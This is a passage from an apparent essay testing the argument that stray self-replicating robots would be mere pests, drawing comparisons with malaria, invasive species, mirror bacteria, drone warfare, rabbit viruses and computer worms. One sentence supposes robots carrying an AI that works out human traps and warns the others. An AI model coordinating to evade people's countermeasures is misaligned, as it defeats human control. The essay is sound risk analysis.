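Malaria killed about 634,000 people in 2025, some 6,000 more than in 2024, according to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates published in December 2026 and reported for Reuters in Santhosh's *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says* (2026). WHO also estimated 287 million cases. The case estimates are inexact. WHO's previous annual report put 2024 at 282 million cases, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026), while the new one implies about 278 million. Mosquitoes also spread dengue, which caused more than 12,000 reported deaths in the record year of 2024, according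 to WHO's *Dengue* (2025), and over 1,000 in 2026 up to September, according to ECDC's *Dengue worldwide overview* (2026).

The latest official homicide figures are for 2024. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, or roughly 415,000 deaths in a world of a little over 8 billion. CBS News reports that 83,000 of the victims were women and girls; since about 80 per cent of victims were men, this gives the same total. UNODC, the United Nations crime office, had estimated a higher total of 458,000 for 2021. According to Our World in Data's *Homicides*, UNODC counts any unlawful killing by someone who meant to kill or seriously injure, including terrorist killings but not killings in self-defence.

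Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026). This figure includes both combatants and civilians. According to the broadcaster DW, it covers conflicts involving at least one state, conflicts between other groups, and one-sided attacks on civilians. The United Nations' figure for 2025 is much lower, at 37,163 deaths, because it counts only civilians whose deaths it has documented. It could not establish whether another 13,165 of the dead were civilians.

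| Cause | Year | Deaths | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2025 | 634,000 | everyone who died of the disease, by WHO's estimate |
| Homicide | 2024 | about 415,000 | unlawful killings with intent to kill or seriously injure |
| Organised violence | 2025 | about 244,600 | combatants and civilians |

Homicide and organised violence add up to about 660,000 deaths, but some people are probably counted in both. The Uppsala programme's count includes 14,500 deaths in fights between groups such as Mexican drug cartels and 76,500 in one-sided attacks on civilians, and many of those killings could also qualify as homicides. Leaving out both categories would bring the total down to about 570,000. Malaria therefore kills about as many people in a year as homicide and organised violence combined.

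So even if stray robots were "at worst pests", they could still do serious harm. Mosquitoes, the pest argument's own example, are both a nuisance and a serious danger, though the argument contrasts the two. If stray robots were as bad as mosquitoes, they would be one of the leading threats to human life.

The argument also depends on people dealing with the pest, and malaria is a discouraging example there too. People have had bed nets and effective drugs for decades and now have vaccines. WHO certified Georgia, Suriname and East Timor as malaria-free in 2025, bringing the total to 47 countries and one territory. Yet between 2015 and 2025, cases rose from 59 to 64.2 per 1,000 people at risk. Funding in 2025 was $3.55 billion, about 38 per cent of what was needed, and Santhosh quotes a WHO official who says most countries are vaccinating fewer people than planned. About 95 per cent of the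 deaths in 2024 were in Africa.

How much harm a pest does therefore depends a good deal on whether the people living with it can afford to fight it. Freitas and Merkle expect people to keep managing replicators successfully, and in Georgia they have. Robots that stole electricity would probably meet a quick and well-funded response in a rich city, but they might last a lot longer somewhere that can't afford enough bed nets.

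### Why robots would not kill the way mosquitoes do

A mosquito bite by itself only itches. Mosquitoes kill people because a few dozen of the roughly 3,500 species carry parasites or viruses that can also live in humans. Infected female mosquitoes pass on the malaria parasite when they bite, according to WHO's *Fact sheet about malaria*.

Dengue shows how much biology is involved when a pest spreads disease. After a mosquito drinks an infected person's blood, the virus multiplies in the mosquito's gut and then spreads through its body to the salivary glands. This takes about 8 to 12 days in warm weather. The mosquito can then infect people for the rest of its life.

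A robot could not spread disease the way a mosquito does, because it has no gut for a virus or parasite to multiply in and does not feed on blood. Malaria deaths are therefore no guide to how many people stray robots would kill. An insect that does not spread disease would probably be a better comparison.

Robots could help real mosquitoes, though, because heaps of discarded robots would collect rainwater. WHO advises people to clear away solid waste and artificial containers that hold water, since the mosquitoes that spread dengue lay their eggs there. The closest robotic counterpart to a mosquito-borne parasite is malicious software, which could spread through otherwise harmless robots.

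Most of the direct damage would be to things people rely on. A robot might recognise copper without knowing that the cable in front of it controls a railway's signals. Tapping a live power line can start a fire, and so can a damaged lithium battery. Robots could also block drains or cover ground where plants used to grow.

Damage like this can kill people indirectly. When a winter storm cut off power to millions of homes in Texas in February 2021, state officials counted 246 deaths, many of them from cold. It would take about seven disasters of that size every day to kill as many people as malaria does. Robots that lived on scrap and stolen electricity would probably kill far fewer people than malaria does, which counts in favour of the pest argument. Robots that took over farmland might be far worse, since a failed harvest can affect many more people than a power cut.

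### Invasive species

Invasive species are a better comparison. These are organisms that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, to a new place where they spread and do damage. Most do harm by eating, clogging or crowding out other things, much as robots would. They often thrive because the predators and diseases that limited their numbers at home did not come with them, and robots would have no predators or diseases anywhere.

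In 2023, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research on nature for governments, estimated that invasive species cost more than $423 billion in 2019. It found that this cost had at least quadrupled every decade since 1970. Invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded plant and animal extinctions, and were the only cause of 16 per cent.

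IPBES also found that people had established more than 37,000 species outside their natural range, and that about 3,500 of these were known to be harmful. As far as anyone knows, roughly nine out of ten do little harm, so the pest view would probably be right about any one of them. The total cost is enormous because people have moved so many species and a few of the harmful ones do great damage.

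The brown tree snake is one of those. It reached Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Guam's birds had never faced a snake that climbed trees and hunted at night. They began to disappear, and for years people suspected pesticides or disease. In the 1980s the ecologist Julie Savidge showed that the snake was responsible. By then most of the island's native forest birds were gone, including some that lived nowhere else.

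The snakes also climb power poles and accidentally short-circuit the lines. The biologist Thomas Fritts counted more than 1,600 power cuts that they caused between 1978 and 1997, and estimated the cost at more than $4 million a year. The snakes don't seek out people, and their weak venom is dangerous mainly to babies.

The United States has been trying to get rid of the snakes for more than thirty years. Trappers bait traps with live mice, and dogs search outgoing cargo. Helicopters have dropped dead mice containing paracetamol, which is poisonous to the snakes. This work has helped to keep the snakes from settling in Hawaii and has reduced their numbers in some parts of Guam, but a great many remain on the island. In 2020 biologists found them on Cocos Island, about a mile off Guam's coast, where conservationists had released one of Guam's surviving native bird species.

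The snake behaves much as the pest argument expects a stray robot to behave. It looks for food, breeds, avoids being caught and has no hostility toward anyone. It is a nuisance to most people on Guam, but it was a catastrophe for the island's wildlife, and people noticed the cause only after about thirty years. Whether the snake is "merely a pest" depends on whether we count the harm to birds.

According to the IPBES assessment, 88 per cent of about 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive species on islands succeeded. People have even eradicated a mosquito species from part of South America. In 1930 an entomologist found *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's most dangerous malaria mosquitoes, in the Brazilian port of Natal. It had probably crossed the Atlantic on a fast ship from Dakar. Over the next few years it spread along the coast and inland, and in 1938 it caused an epidemic that killed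 at least 14,000 people.

Fred Soper of the Rockefeller Foundation then led a campaign of several thousand workers, who sprayed houses and poisoned the pools where the larvae grew. By the end of 1940 the species had vanished from Brazil. It bred in small sunny pools near people's homes, which helped the workers find it. Another invasive malaria mosquito, *Anopheles stephensi*, is now spreading rapidly and threatens African cities, according to Malaria No More's *Malaria Resources*.

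Soper's success is encouraging for anyone who might have to clear a city of scrap-eating robots, because the robots too would have to come to a few predictable places for material and power. Robots that needed only sunlight and soil could be almost anywhere, so they would be much harder to find.

### Why the last few are the hardest to remove

Suppose the robots have stopped copying themselves and searchers find 5 per cent of the remaining ones each day. Reducing their number from 1,000 to 100 takes about 45 days, and so does reducing it from ten to one. The searchers remove 900 robots in the first period and nine in the second, so each robot in the second period takes, on average, 100 times as long to find.

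This assumes that every robot is equally easy to catch, which is too optimistic for most pests. On Guam, traps baited with mice tend to miss the smallest snakes, because young snakes mostly eat lizards. As trappers catch more snakes, a growing share of those left are ones that do not go into traps. The trappers need a second method for those, and perhaps a third for any the second misses.

Eradication campaigns tend to run out of money and patience when the pest becomes rare. It then does little damage, so further spending is hard to justify, and the people hunting it will lose their jobs if they succeed. The British government dealt with this when it set out to eradicate coypu, large South American rodents that had escaped from fur farms in the 1930s and burrowed into river banks in eastern England. In 1981 it hired 24 trappers and promised them a bonus of up to three years' pay if they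 finished within ten years, and they had finished by 1989.

Robots would be harder to eradicate than coypus in one way, because a single survivor could copy itself and start again. Animals that reproduce sexually have to find a mate, so a scattered population may die out before anyone catches the last one.

In other ways, robots would be easier to eradicate than living pests. A robot that charges from the mains adds to somebody's electricity bill, and one that uses radio can be located by its signal. As long as robots need factory-made chips, people can also stop them from replicating by cutting off the supply, without having to find every last one.

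### How resistance arises

Trying to kill a pest can make it harder to kill. Mosquitoes' resistance to insecticides, for example, begins with differences among them that exist before anyone sprays.

Pyrethroids, the insecticides on most bed nets, work by jamming a channel in the insect's nerve cells. In some mosquitoes, a mutation has changed the channel's shape, so the insecticide fits it poorly. Others make more of the enzymes that break the insecticide down. These mosquitoes are more likely to survive near a treated net, and their offspring inherit the protection.

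Resistance can spread fast. In a simplified case, one mosquito in a million is completely resistant, its offspring are too, and the insecticide kills 99 per cent of the others in every generation. The resistant share of the survivors is about one in 10,000 after the first generation, one in 100 after the second and half after the third. In practice, resistance usually takes years to spread, because many mosquitoes never touch the insecticide and most resistant ones have only partial protection. Arnaud Le Menach of WHO warned in December 2026 that funding cuts could make it harder for countries to detect and respond to resistance, according to Santhosh.

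Mosquitoes that resist an insecticide pass their resistance on through their genes. Robots would develop resistance in this way only if their blueprints varied. Suppose that people broadcast a signal that shuts stray robots down, and one robot survives because its receiver is broken. It builds its copies from a blueprint that describes a working receiver, so the next broadcast will shut them down.

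If the fault were in the blueprint, every copy would have it, and the signal would soon be useless. Checking or encrypting blueprints would therefore also help keep people's weapons against the robots effective.

Perfect copying would also help the people trapping the robots. Banana growers once sold mostly one variety, the Gros Michel, and all the plants were clones. A fungus that could kill one could kill them all, and by the 1960s it had largely driven the variety out of the export trade. Similarly, a trap that worked on one of a million identical robots should work on the rest, unless they carried an AI system that could work out what the trap was and tell the others.

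### Mirror bacteria

Mosquitoes and tree snakes evolved, but scientists also worry about mirror bacteria, a replicator that people might build, though nobody has yet.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each for its main machinery, such as "left-handed" amino acids in proteins and "right-handed" sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

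In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells. They pointed out that immune systems detect and break down germs with molecules that have to fit the germ's own. A mirror bacterium's molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones, so much of the immune response might fail against it, in people and in many other animals and plants. Outdoors, the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might have little effect on it.

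Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They thought the technology was at least ten years away. They also doubted that built-in safeguards would be enough, since these can fail or someone can deliberately remove them.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has since recommended a moratorium on creating mirror organisms. There is less agreement about how much research should stop. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in Nature in 2025 that a complete mirror organism was still a long way off and that work on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs, should continue.

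If the scientists' warning is right, replicators can be dangerous even when nobody misuses them. The scientists did worry about misuse, but a mirror bacterium made for good reasons could do just as much harm if it escaped from the laboratory and grew where nothing could stop it.

Metal robots would resemble mirror bacteria in having no natural enemies, but the other dangers don't carry over. A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because it could grow inside a body, would be too small to see, and might multiply within hours. A robot the size of a dog couldn't grow in anyone's lungs. It would need motors and chips, it would rust, and the copper it took would be visibly missing. Mirror bacteria are therefore much better evidence about grey goo than about any robot that could turn up in a scrapyard.

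## What people do with armed robots, and what copying would add

People use armed robots to kill and injure others every day, but no stray self-replicating robot has ever hurt anyone, because nobody has built one that could survive on its own. Most of the evidence for treating people as the main threat now comes from the war in Ukraine.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine makes about 10 million drones a year and hopes to make 20 million with foreign help, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). People were sceptical when President Volodymyr Zelensky first promised a million. The state's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in part of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, as Powers reported in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Many of the drones are cheap quadcopters that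 carry a camera and a small explosive charge.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by its drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, about a thousand a day (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). ArmyInform belongs to the ministry, so this is one side's figure, though the ministry says it has video of every strike.

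Ukraine attributed 96 per cent of Russian casualties in March to drones, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026). The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, gives a lower estimate of 70 to 80 per cent of the killed and wounded in both armies. The Latvian figure is older, and drones have probably become more important since. Ukraine's method also favours drones, because it counts casualties it has on video, and drones, unlike shells, carry cameras.

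Both estimates combine the dead with the wounded. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, put Russia's casualties since 2022 at about 1.4 million, including 450,000 dead. If drone casualties die at the same rate, which is only a guess, Ukraine's drones would have killed nearly 100,000 people in those ten months. Malaria kills about five times that many in a year, but across dozens of countries, while these deaths come mostly from one front line.

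Civilian deaths are lower and better documented. In October 2026 at least 372 civilians died and 1,981 were injured, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Short-range drones killed 68 of them and long-range weapons killed 177. The mission counts missiles and long-range drones together, so drones killed between 68 and 245 people, or 18 to 66 per cent of the total. Russian authorities said at least 149 more people died in occupied territory and in Russia, but the mission could not check most of those reports.

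The mission counted 2,957 civilian deaths from January to October, more than in all of 2025. Almost 18,000 civilians have died since February 2022, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026).

Some of this harm would have happened without robots. Both armies had artillery before they had many drones, and they would presumably fire more shells if they had fewer drones. One of the deadliest attacks on civilians of the war came on 2 November 2026, when bombs hit a school and its shelter in the town of Komyshuvakha. Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, the mission reported in *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The record is strong evidence that people will use robots to kill on a huge scale, but weaker evidence of how many extra deaths the robots cause.

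### Who chooses the target

The United Nations describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most drones in Ukraine do not fit that description, because a pilot watches the video from the drone's camera, finds a target and flies the drone into it.

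In June 2025 Ukraine trucked drones close to four Russian military bases, the farthest several thousand kilometres from the front, and launched them from there. Zelensky said that the operation took a year and a half to prepare and that each of the 117 drones had its own operator. In the pest argument, this kind of planning is what distinguishes a person from a stray robot.

In many newer drones, the pilot picks the target and software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. McCabe reports that Ukraine has also struck deep inside Russia with "AI-enabled" drones, a term that can cover anything from navigating without satellites to choosing what to hit.

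Weapons that choose their own targets existed before this war. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. In 2021, United Nations investigators reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before. They did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating alone.

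A person who sends either kind of weapon to hurt people is misusing a robot, so both can count toward the pest argument. But the difference affects how many weapons one person can use, because a pilot can fly only one of these small attack drones at a time, while one person could launch a thousand that find their own targets.

### Armed groups, criminals and the police

In 2008 the roboticist Noel Sharkey warned that terrorists might soon use robots, and within a decade his warning had come at least partly true. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone belonging to Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. The group also dropped grenades from hobby drones during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018 attackers sent 13 home-made drones at two Russian bases in Syria, though Russia said it had stopped them all.

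Mexican drug cartels have learned to drop explosives from drones on soldiers, rivals and villages. Mexico's defence ministry recorded five such attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Police have also used a robot to kill. In July 2016, officers in Dallas put explosives on a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards a gunman who had shot five policemen dead, and detonated the explosives.

Together, these attacks killed far fewer people than drones now kill in Ukraine in a month. Small groups can buy drones and learn to fly them, and some want to kill as many people as they can. But they can't make or buy millions of drones, and robots that copy themselves might change that.

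### Armed robots on the ground

Ground robots have a much smaller part in the fighting. Ukraine's ground robots completed about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions from the start of 2026 to early September, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*. In the units that use them most, supply and evacuation make up about 95% of their tasks, Farr writes in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026). They bring batteries and ammunition to the front and carry the wounded back.

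*Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) lists 7,511 ground robot missions in January and 25,143 in August, a doubling about every four months. People achieved this growth by building more robots and finding more for them to do, and none of the robots copied itself.

In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines with no soldiers alongside, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe thought the loss would matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

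Russia has also lost a great many ground robots, though the total is unclear. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 in 2026, but, as Vivdych points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, its General Staff listed only 3,213 for the whole war up to 23 November. Perhaps the larger figure includes robots that Russia repaired. Either way, ground robots on this front are easy to find and destroy, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who might one day have to clear stray ones from a city.

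### What keeps the numbers down

Armies would use more robots if they could get them, and the most obvious limit is factory output. The Latvian report describes Russian arms plants that work several shifts at full capacity and are short of workers. Russia still raised its launches of Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design, from about 85 a day in January 2025 to between 170 and 190 that November.

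Money is another limit. Citing internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, Zelensky said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Few armed groups could spend a thousandth of that, or $12 million.

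Both armies also depend on imported motors, chips, cameras and batteries, many of them Chinese. They need operators, who take weeks to train and whom the enemy tries hard to kill.

Fear of reprisal is harder to measure. It clearly has not prevented the war, but it does affect how people use weapons. A government that attacks a neighbour with drones risks strikes on its own cities and power stations, and a criminal who drops a grenade on a police station can expect the police to search for him.

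### Which of these limits copying would lift

An attacker with a robot that made every part of itself from scrap would not need factories or suppliers. Money would also matter less once somebody had paid for the design. The design would probably cost far more than an armed group could afford, but the group might steal it, or steal a robot.

A robot that still needed factory-made chips and motors would help much less, since those are among the parts that limit drone makers now.

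Copying robots would not fix the shortage of operators. If the robots need steering, a group with fifty pilots could use only a tiny fraction of a million of them at a time. To make much use of a large population, an attacker would need robots that also chose their own targets, or that did damage without targets, for instance by stripping copper from anything they found.

Copying would make reprisal more difficult. With a doubling time of 30 days, one robot would take about 20 months to become a million, and by then the person who released it could be on another continent and the first robot could have been scrapped. Investigators might never learn where the outbreak began. But the police would also have months to find the robots while there were only a few hundred.

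At the same doubling rate, one robot would take nearly two years, or a little over 23 doublings, to become 10 million, the number of drones Ukraine's factories already make in one year. An attacker who began with a thousand robots would still need about 13 months. A government with factories would gain little from copying at that speed, and it would give up control of the result.

A small group with no factories would gain far more from self-replicating robots than an army would, since it has no other way to get 10 million robots. Joy's fear that replication would give small groups the power of states therefore looks better founded than the idea that armies would want replicators. But his fear depends on robots that need nothing from a factory, and no one is close to building those.

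### A weapon that nobody can aim or call back

Even an attacker who had such a robot might not find it very useful. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought grey goo would be almost useless to an army, and the likely reasons mostly apply to larger robots too.

An army usually wants to destroy particular things, such as the enemy's radar, while keeping the port intact and its own soldiers alive. A replicator that spreads by itself goes wherever it finds power and material, which may be in the attacker's own country. Poison gas posed a similar problem at Loos in 1915, when the British released chlorine and the wind in places carried it back into their own trenches.

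A replicator might also be impossible to recall. During a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, in Ukraine's Kherson region, the UN mission recorded no civilian casualties there from attacks, but it continued to record casualties from mines. Drone operators can stop when their commanders tell them to, but mines stay dangerous after the people who laid them have agreed to stop. A weaponised replicator that couldn't be recalled would also stay dangerous, and it would keep increasing in number.

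Self-replicating weapons would also multiply slowly unless they were very small. An enemy that noticed the robots in the second month could destroy them and use ordinary weapons against whoever sent them. Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that conventional weapons would be easier to build than dangerous replicators and more likely to attract investment.

A government might build self-replicating weapons even if they had little military value. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which included work on smallpox. Smallpox is extremely hard to aim or recall, but some officials evidently thought it worth having, perhaps as a last resort or because they assumed the Americans had it.

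An attacker could also make a replicator easier to control by building in some of the safeguards meant to prevent accidents, such as an end date. That would reduce the risk of runaway copying, but it would also remove some of an army's reasons for not wanting such a weapon.

Blackmail, the use that the Center suggested, would stop working once the robots were released, unless the blackmailer had an off switch. The blackmailer would then have to convince the victims that the switch worked without revealing how. If the blackmailer was bluffing or mistaken about the switch, no one could stop the robots from replicating.

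### People who release things to see what happens

Some people would release a replicator even if they had no demands to make and no enemy to attack. Freitas and Merkle quote the journalist Clive Thompson, who spent time with virus writers in 2004. The most skilled writers published their code but did not spread the viruses themselves. One kept his main machine off the internet so that nothing could get out, and some sent new viruses to antivirus companies first. "Script kiddies", often teenagers, downloaded the viruses and released them.

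One person had the skill to write the virus, but someone without that skill released it, so each could feel that the other was to blame. This complicates any argument that divides people into the responsible and the malicious.

For now, physical robots are protected by being much harder to copy than software. A teenager who downloads a blueprint for a robot still needs tools, parts and patience to build it. A working self-replicating robot would remove much of that protection, because anyone who had one could use it to make another. Bowyer wanted people to use their RepRap printers to make more for others, which was generous, and safe because somebody has to assemble each printer by hand.

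### Whether the defenders would need replicators

If someone did release a dangerous replicator, the defenders might want replicators of their own. Brad Templeton, who was working with the Foresight Institute, reports in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made this point to him over dinner in 2005. Kurzweil suspected that nanotechnologists had dropped self-replicating machines largely for political reasons. He thought they would still need them against malevolent ones, because only machines that also multiplied could keep up.

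Templeton answered with a calculation that assumes a defensive machine takes half an hour to build and its self-copying equipment takes another half an hour. Replicators would then double every hour, so one would take 30 hours to become a billion. A standing factory with a billion tiny arms could make a billion simple defenders in the first half-hour, because they don't need copying equipment. Similarly, the body makes red blood cells, which cannot divide, in the bone marrow.

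After *t* hours the factory has made 2*t* billion defenders and the replicators number 2^*t*, so the replicators outnumber the defenders after about 36 hours. Templeton accepted that an emergency might call for more defenders than a factory could make in time. In that case he would have the factory expand by building more arms, while people kept the designs and the controls.

His answer is convincing if the factories already exist and are near the outbreak, but otherwise Kurzweil's worry still holds. A government that had built no factories might be tempted to release a defensive replicator because nothing else could grow fast enough, and it would then have two populations of replicators to worry about. Joy objected that an immune system for the biosphere might attack what it was meant to protect, and his objection is stronger if the system also replicates.

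The case for defensive replicators is much weaker when the robots are larger. If a million stray robots can double every 30 days, people have to destroy about 23,000 a day to keep the number from growing. Ukraine already makes about 27,000 drones a day. If every drone found and destroyed one robot, a country at war could just keep up using its existing factories. Many drones would miss, but the robots would reach a million only if the country had ignored them for a long time.

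### When a person starts what nobody can stop

The pest argument treats misuse and runaway replication as different dangers, and says that misuse is the serious one. A release can be both.

In June 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, tried to get rid of the rabbits on his estate by infecting two of them with the virus that causes myxomatosis, a disease that kills most European rabbits. He expected the wall around the estate to contain the disease. By the end of 1954 it had killed about nine in ten of France's wild rabbits and had spread to several other countries. A court fined him 5,000 francs, and the next year a former head of the French forestry service gave him a gold medal.

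Someone who holds the pest view would probably call this human action, because the virus had no plan and those rabbits would have lived if Armand-Delille had not chosen to release it. A critic would call it a runaway, because after the first few weeks neither he nor anyone else in France could have stopped it. Both descriptions are accurate, since he meant to kill the rabbits on his own land but the virus also killed rabbits that nobody had decided to kill.

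Misuse is about what a person intended at the start, and runaway replication is about whether anyone still wants the copying to continue later. An attacker might release robots against one city and welcome their spread for a month, then want them stopped when they reached the attacker's own city. The release would be misuse throughout, and the replication would become a runaway once the attacker no longer wanted it.

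The spread of another rabbit virus comes close to an experiment on whether it matters who starts the copying. In 1995 rabbit haemorrhagic disease escaped from a research trial on an Australian island. In 1997 somebody smuggled it into New Zealand, just after the government had refused to allow it, and farmers helped to spread it between properties. It killed huge numbers of rabbits in both countries. The accidental release and the illegal one had much the same result, as one would expect if the runaway view is right. The farmers did speed up the spread, because they started the disease in many places at once.

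Asking what would have prevented a disaster is more useful than asking whether people or copying caused it, because either side can win the second argument by definition. Every robot has a builder, so a defender of the pest view can trace any disaster back to a person and conclude that people were the danger. A critic can blame copying for every disaster that continued after the person who started it wanted it to stop. Laws, licences and the fear of prison could have stopped Armand-Delille on the morning he infected the rabbits, but by August only something that worked on the virus or the rabbits could have helped.

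If that is right, the pest view is a good guide to what to do before a release but a poor one afterward. It also leaves out careless and overconfident people, who are harder to deter than attackers because they do not expect to do any harm.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In November 2026 the members met in Geneva for a review conference, and many hoped to begin negotiating binding rules.

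The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding agreement or were open to one. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for one, arguing that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the text shrank during the last night. On Friday afternoon the draft still proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", although few delegates seemed to know what that was. At around two in the morning it proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate"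 and the prohibitions had been removed.

A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing this instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it, and Løvold concluded that states that want real rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The pessimists seem closer to the truth, since Russia and the United States can each use their veto again in 2028.

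Even a strong treaty would not have covered most of the killing in Ukraine, because it would have applied only to weapons that select their own targets, and people steer most of the drones there. Such a treaty might matter more in future, as software takes over more of the pilot's work.

### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese firm Unitree, published an open letter about general-purpose robots, such as four-legged robot dogs. They had seen videos of people strapping guns to robots, including some that the companies had made. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) quoted Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, on his concern about "makeshift efforts by individuals".

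The companies promised not to arm these robots or help others to do so, and to review what customers planned to do with them "when possible". They also promised to look into technical features that might reduce the risk. However, they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws (full letter reprinted in Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*).

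The pledge binds only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, did not sign, and arms manufacturers have fitted guns to its machines. Its chief executive said the company would not tell government customers how to use the robots. Within two months of the pledge, a Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped into place by a drone, according to Michigan Tech's *leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022).

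Signatories cannot easily control what happens to a robot after they sell it, either. In 2024, Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has said it does not sell to the military.

### Rules about copying

The Geneva talks and the companies' pledge deal with misuse but not with copying. A robot that stripped copper from railway lines and built more of itself would carry no weapon and select no target. A company could therefore sell it without breaking the pledge, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to it. The closest law is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which covers things that multiply, but only if they are biological.

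Freitas and Merkle propose filling the gap by grading replicators according to risk. Governments already grade explosives this way, letting anyone buy a road flare but limiting plastic explosive to military specialists.

They also quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who warned that bans can backfire. Britain outlawed private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds thought this was why German missiles later fell on London while no British missiles fell on Germany. His argument has some support, since the German army did recruit Wernher von Braun from an amateur rocket club. But the missiles came from an enormous state programme, and the 1875 law did not stop the British government from starting one. The example supports continuing official research, but hardly justifies letting hobbyists experiment with replicators in the open.

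## What self-copying software shows

Computer programs provide the best available evidence of what happens when something copies itself without supervision. A program can copy itself in seconds with few resources, and worms have been spreading through strangers' computers since the 1980s.

A robot has to find or make the parts for its copies, but a worm copies itself onto computers that people have already built. Xenobots depended on people in much the same way, since they could multiply only in a dish that researchers had stocked with frog cells. Worms, however, have billions of computers to spread to, and people keep adding more. So software is good evidence about how replicators spread and how hard they are to remove, but it is almost no evidence about whether robots could do without factory-made parts.

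### Worms that outran their makers

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. He wanted to show how poor its security was and did not mean to damage anything. The worm was supposed to leave a computer alone if it already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake the presence of a copy to keep the worm out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. This rate was far too high, and copies piled up until computers slowed severely or crashed. About 6,000 computers were affected, according to a widely repeated guess.

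Morris and a friend soon sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. An appeal court later put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each site. Congress's auditors estimated the total at between $100,000 and $10 million. Like the doctor who infected France's rabbits, Morris was fortunate. He paid a fine of about $10,000 and later became a professor at MIT.

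NotPetya, released in June 2017, was an attack from the start. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, which had planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. Within hours it spread beyond Ukraine, hitting the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts the damage at more than $10 billion. Nobody outside the Russian government can be sure how much of the harm was unintended. NotPetya's makers may not have cared where it spread, but they presumably did not mean to hit Rosneft.

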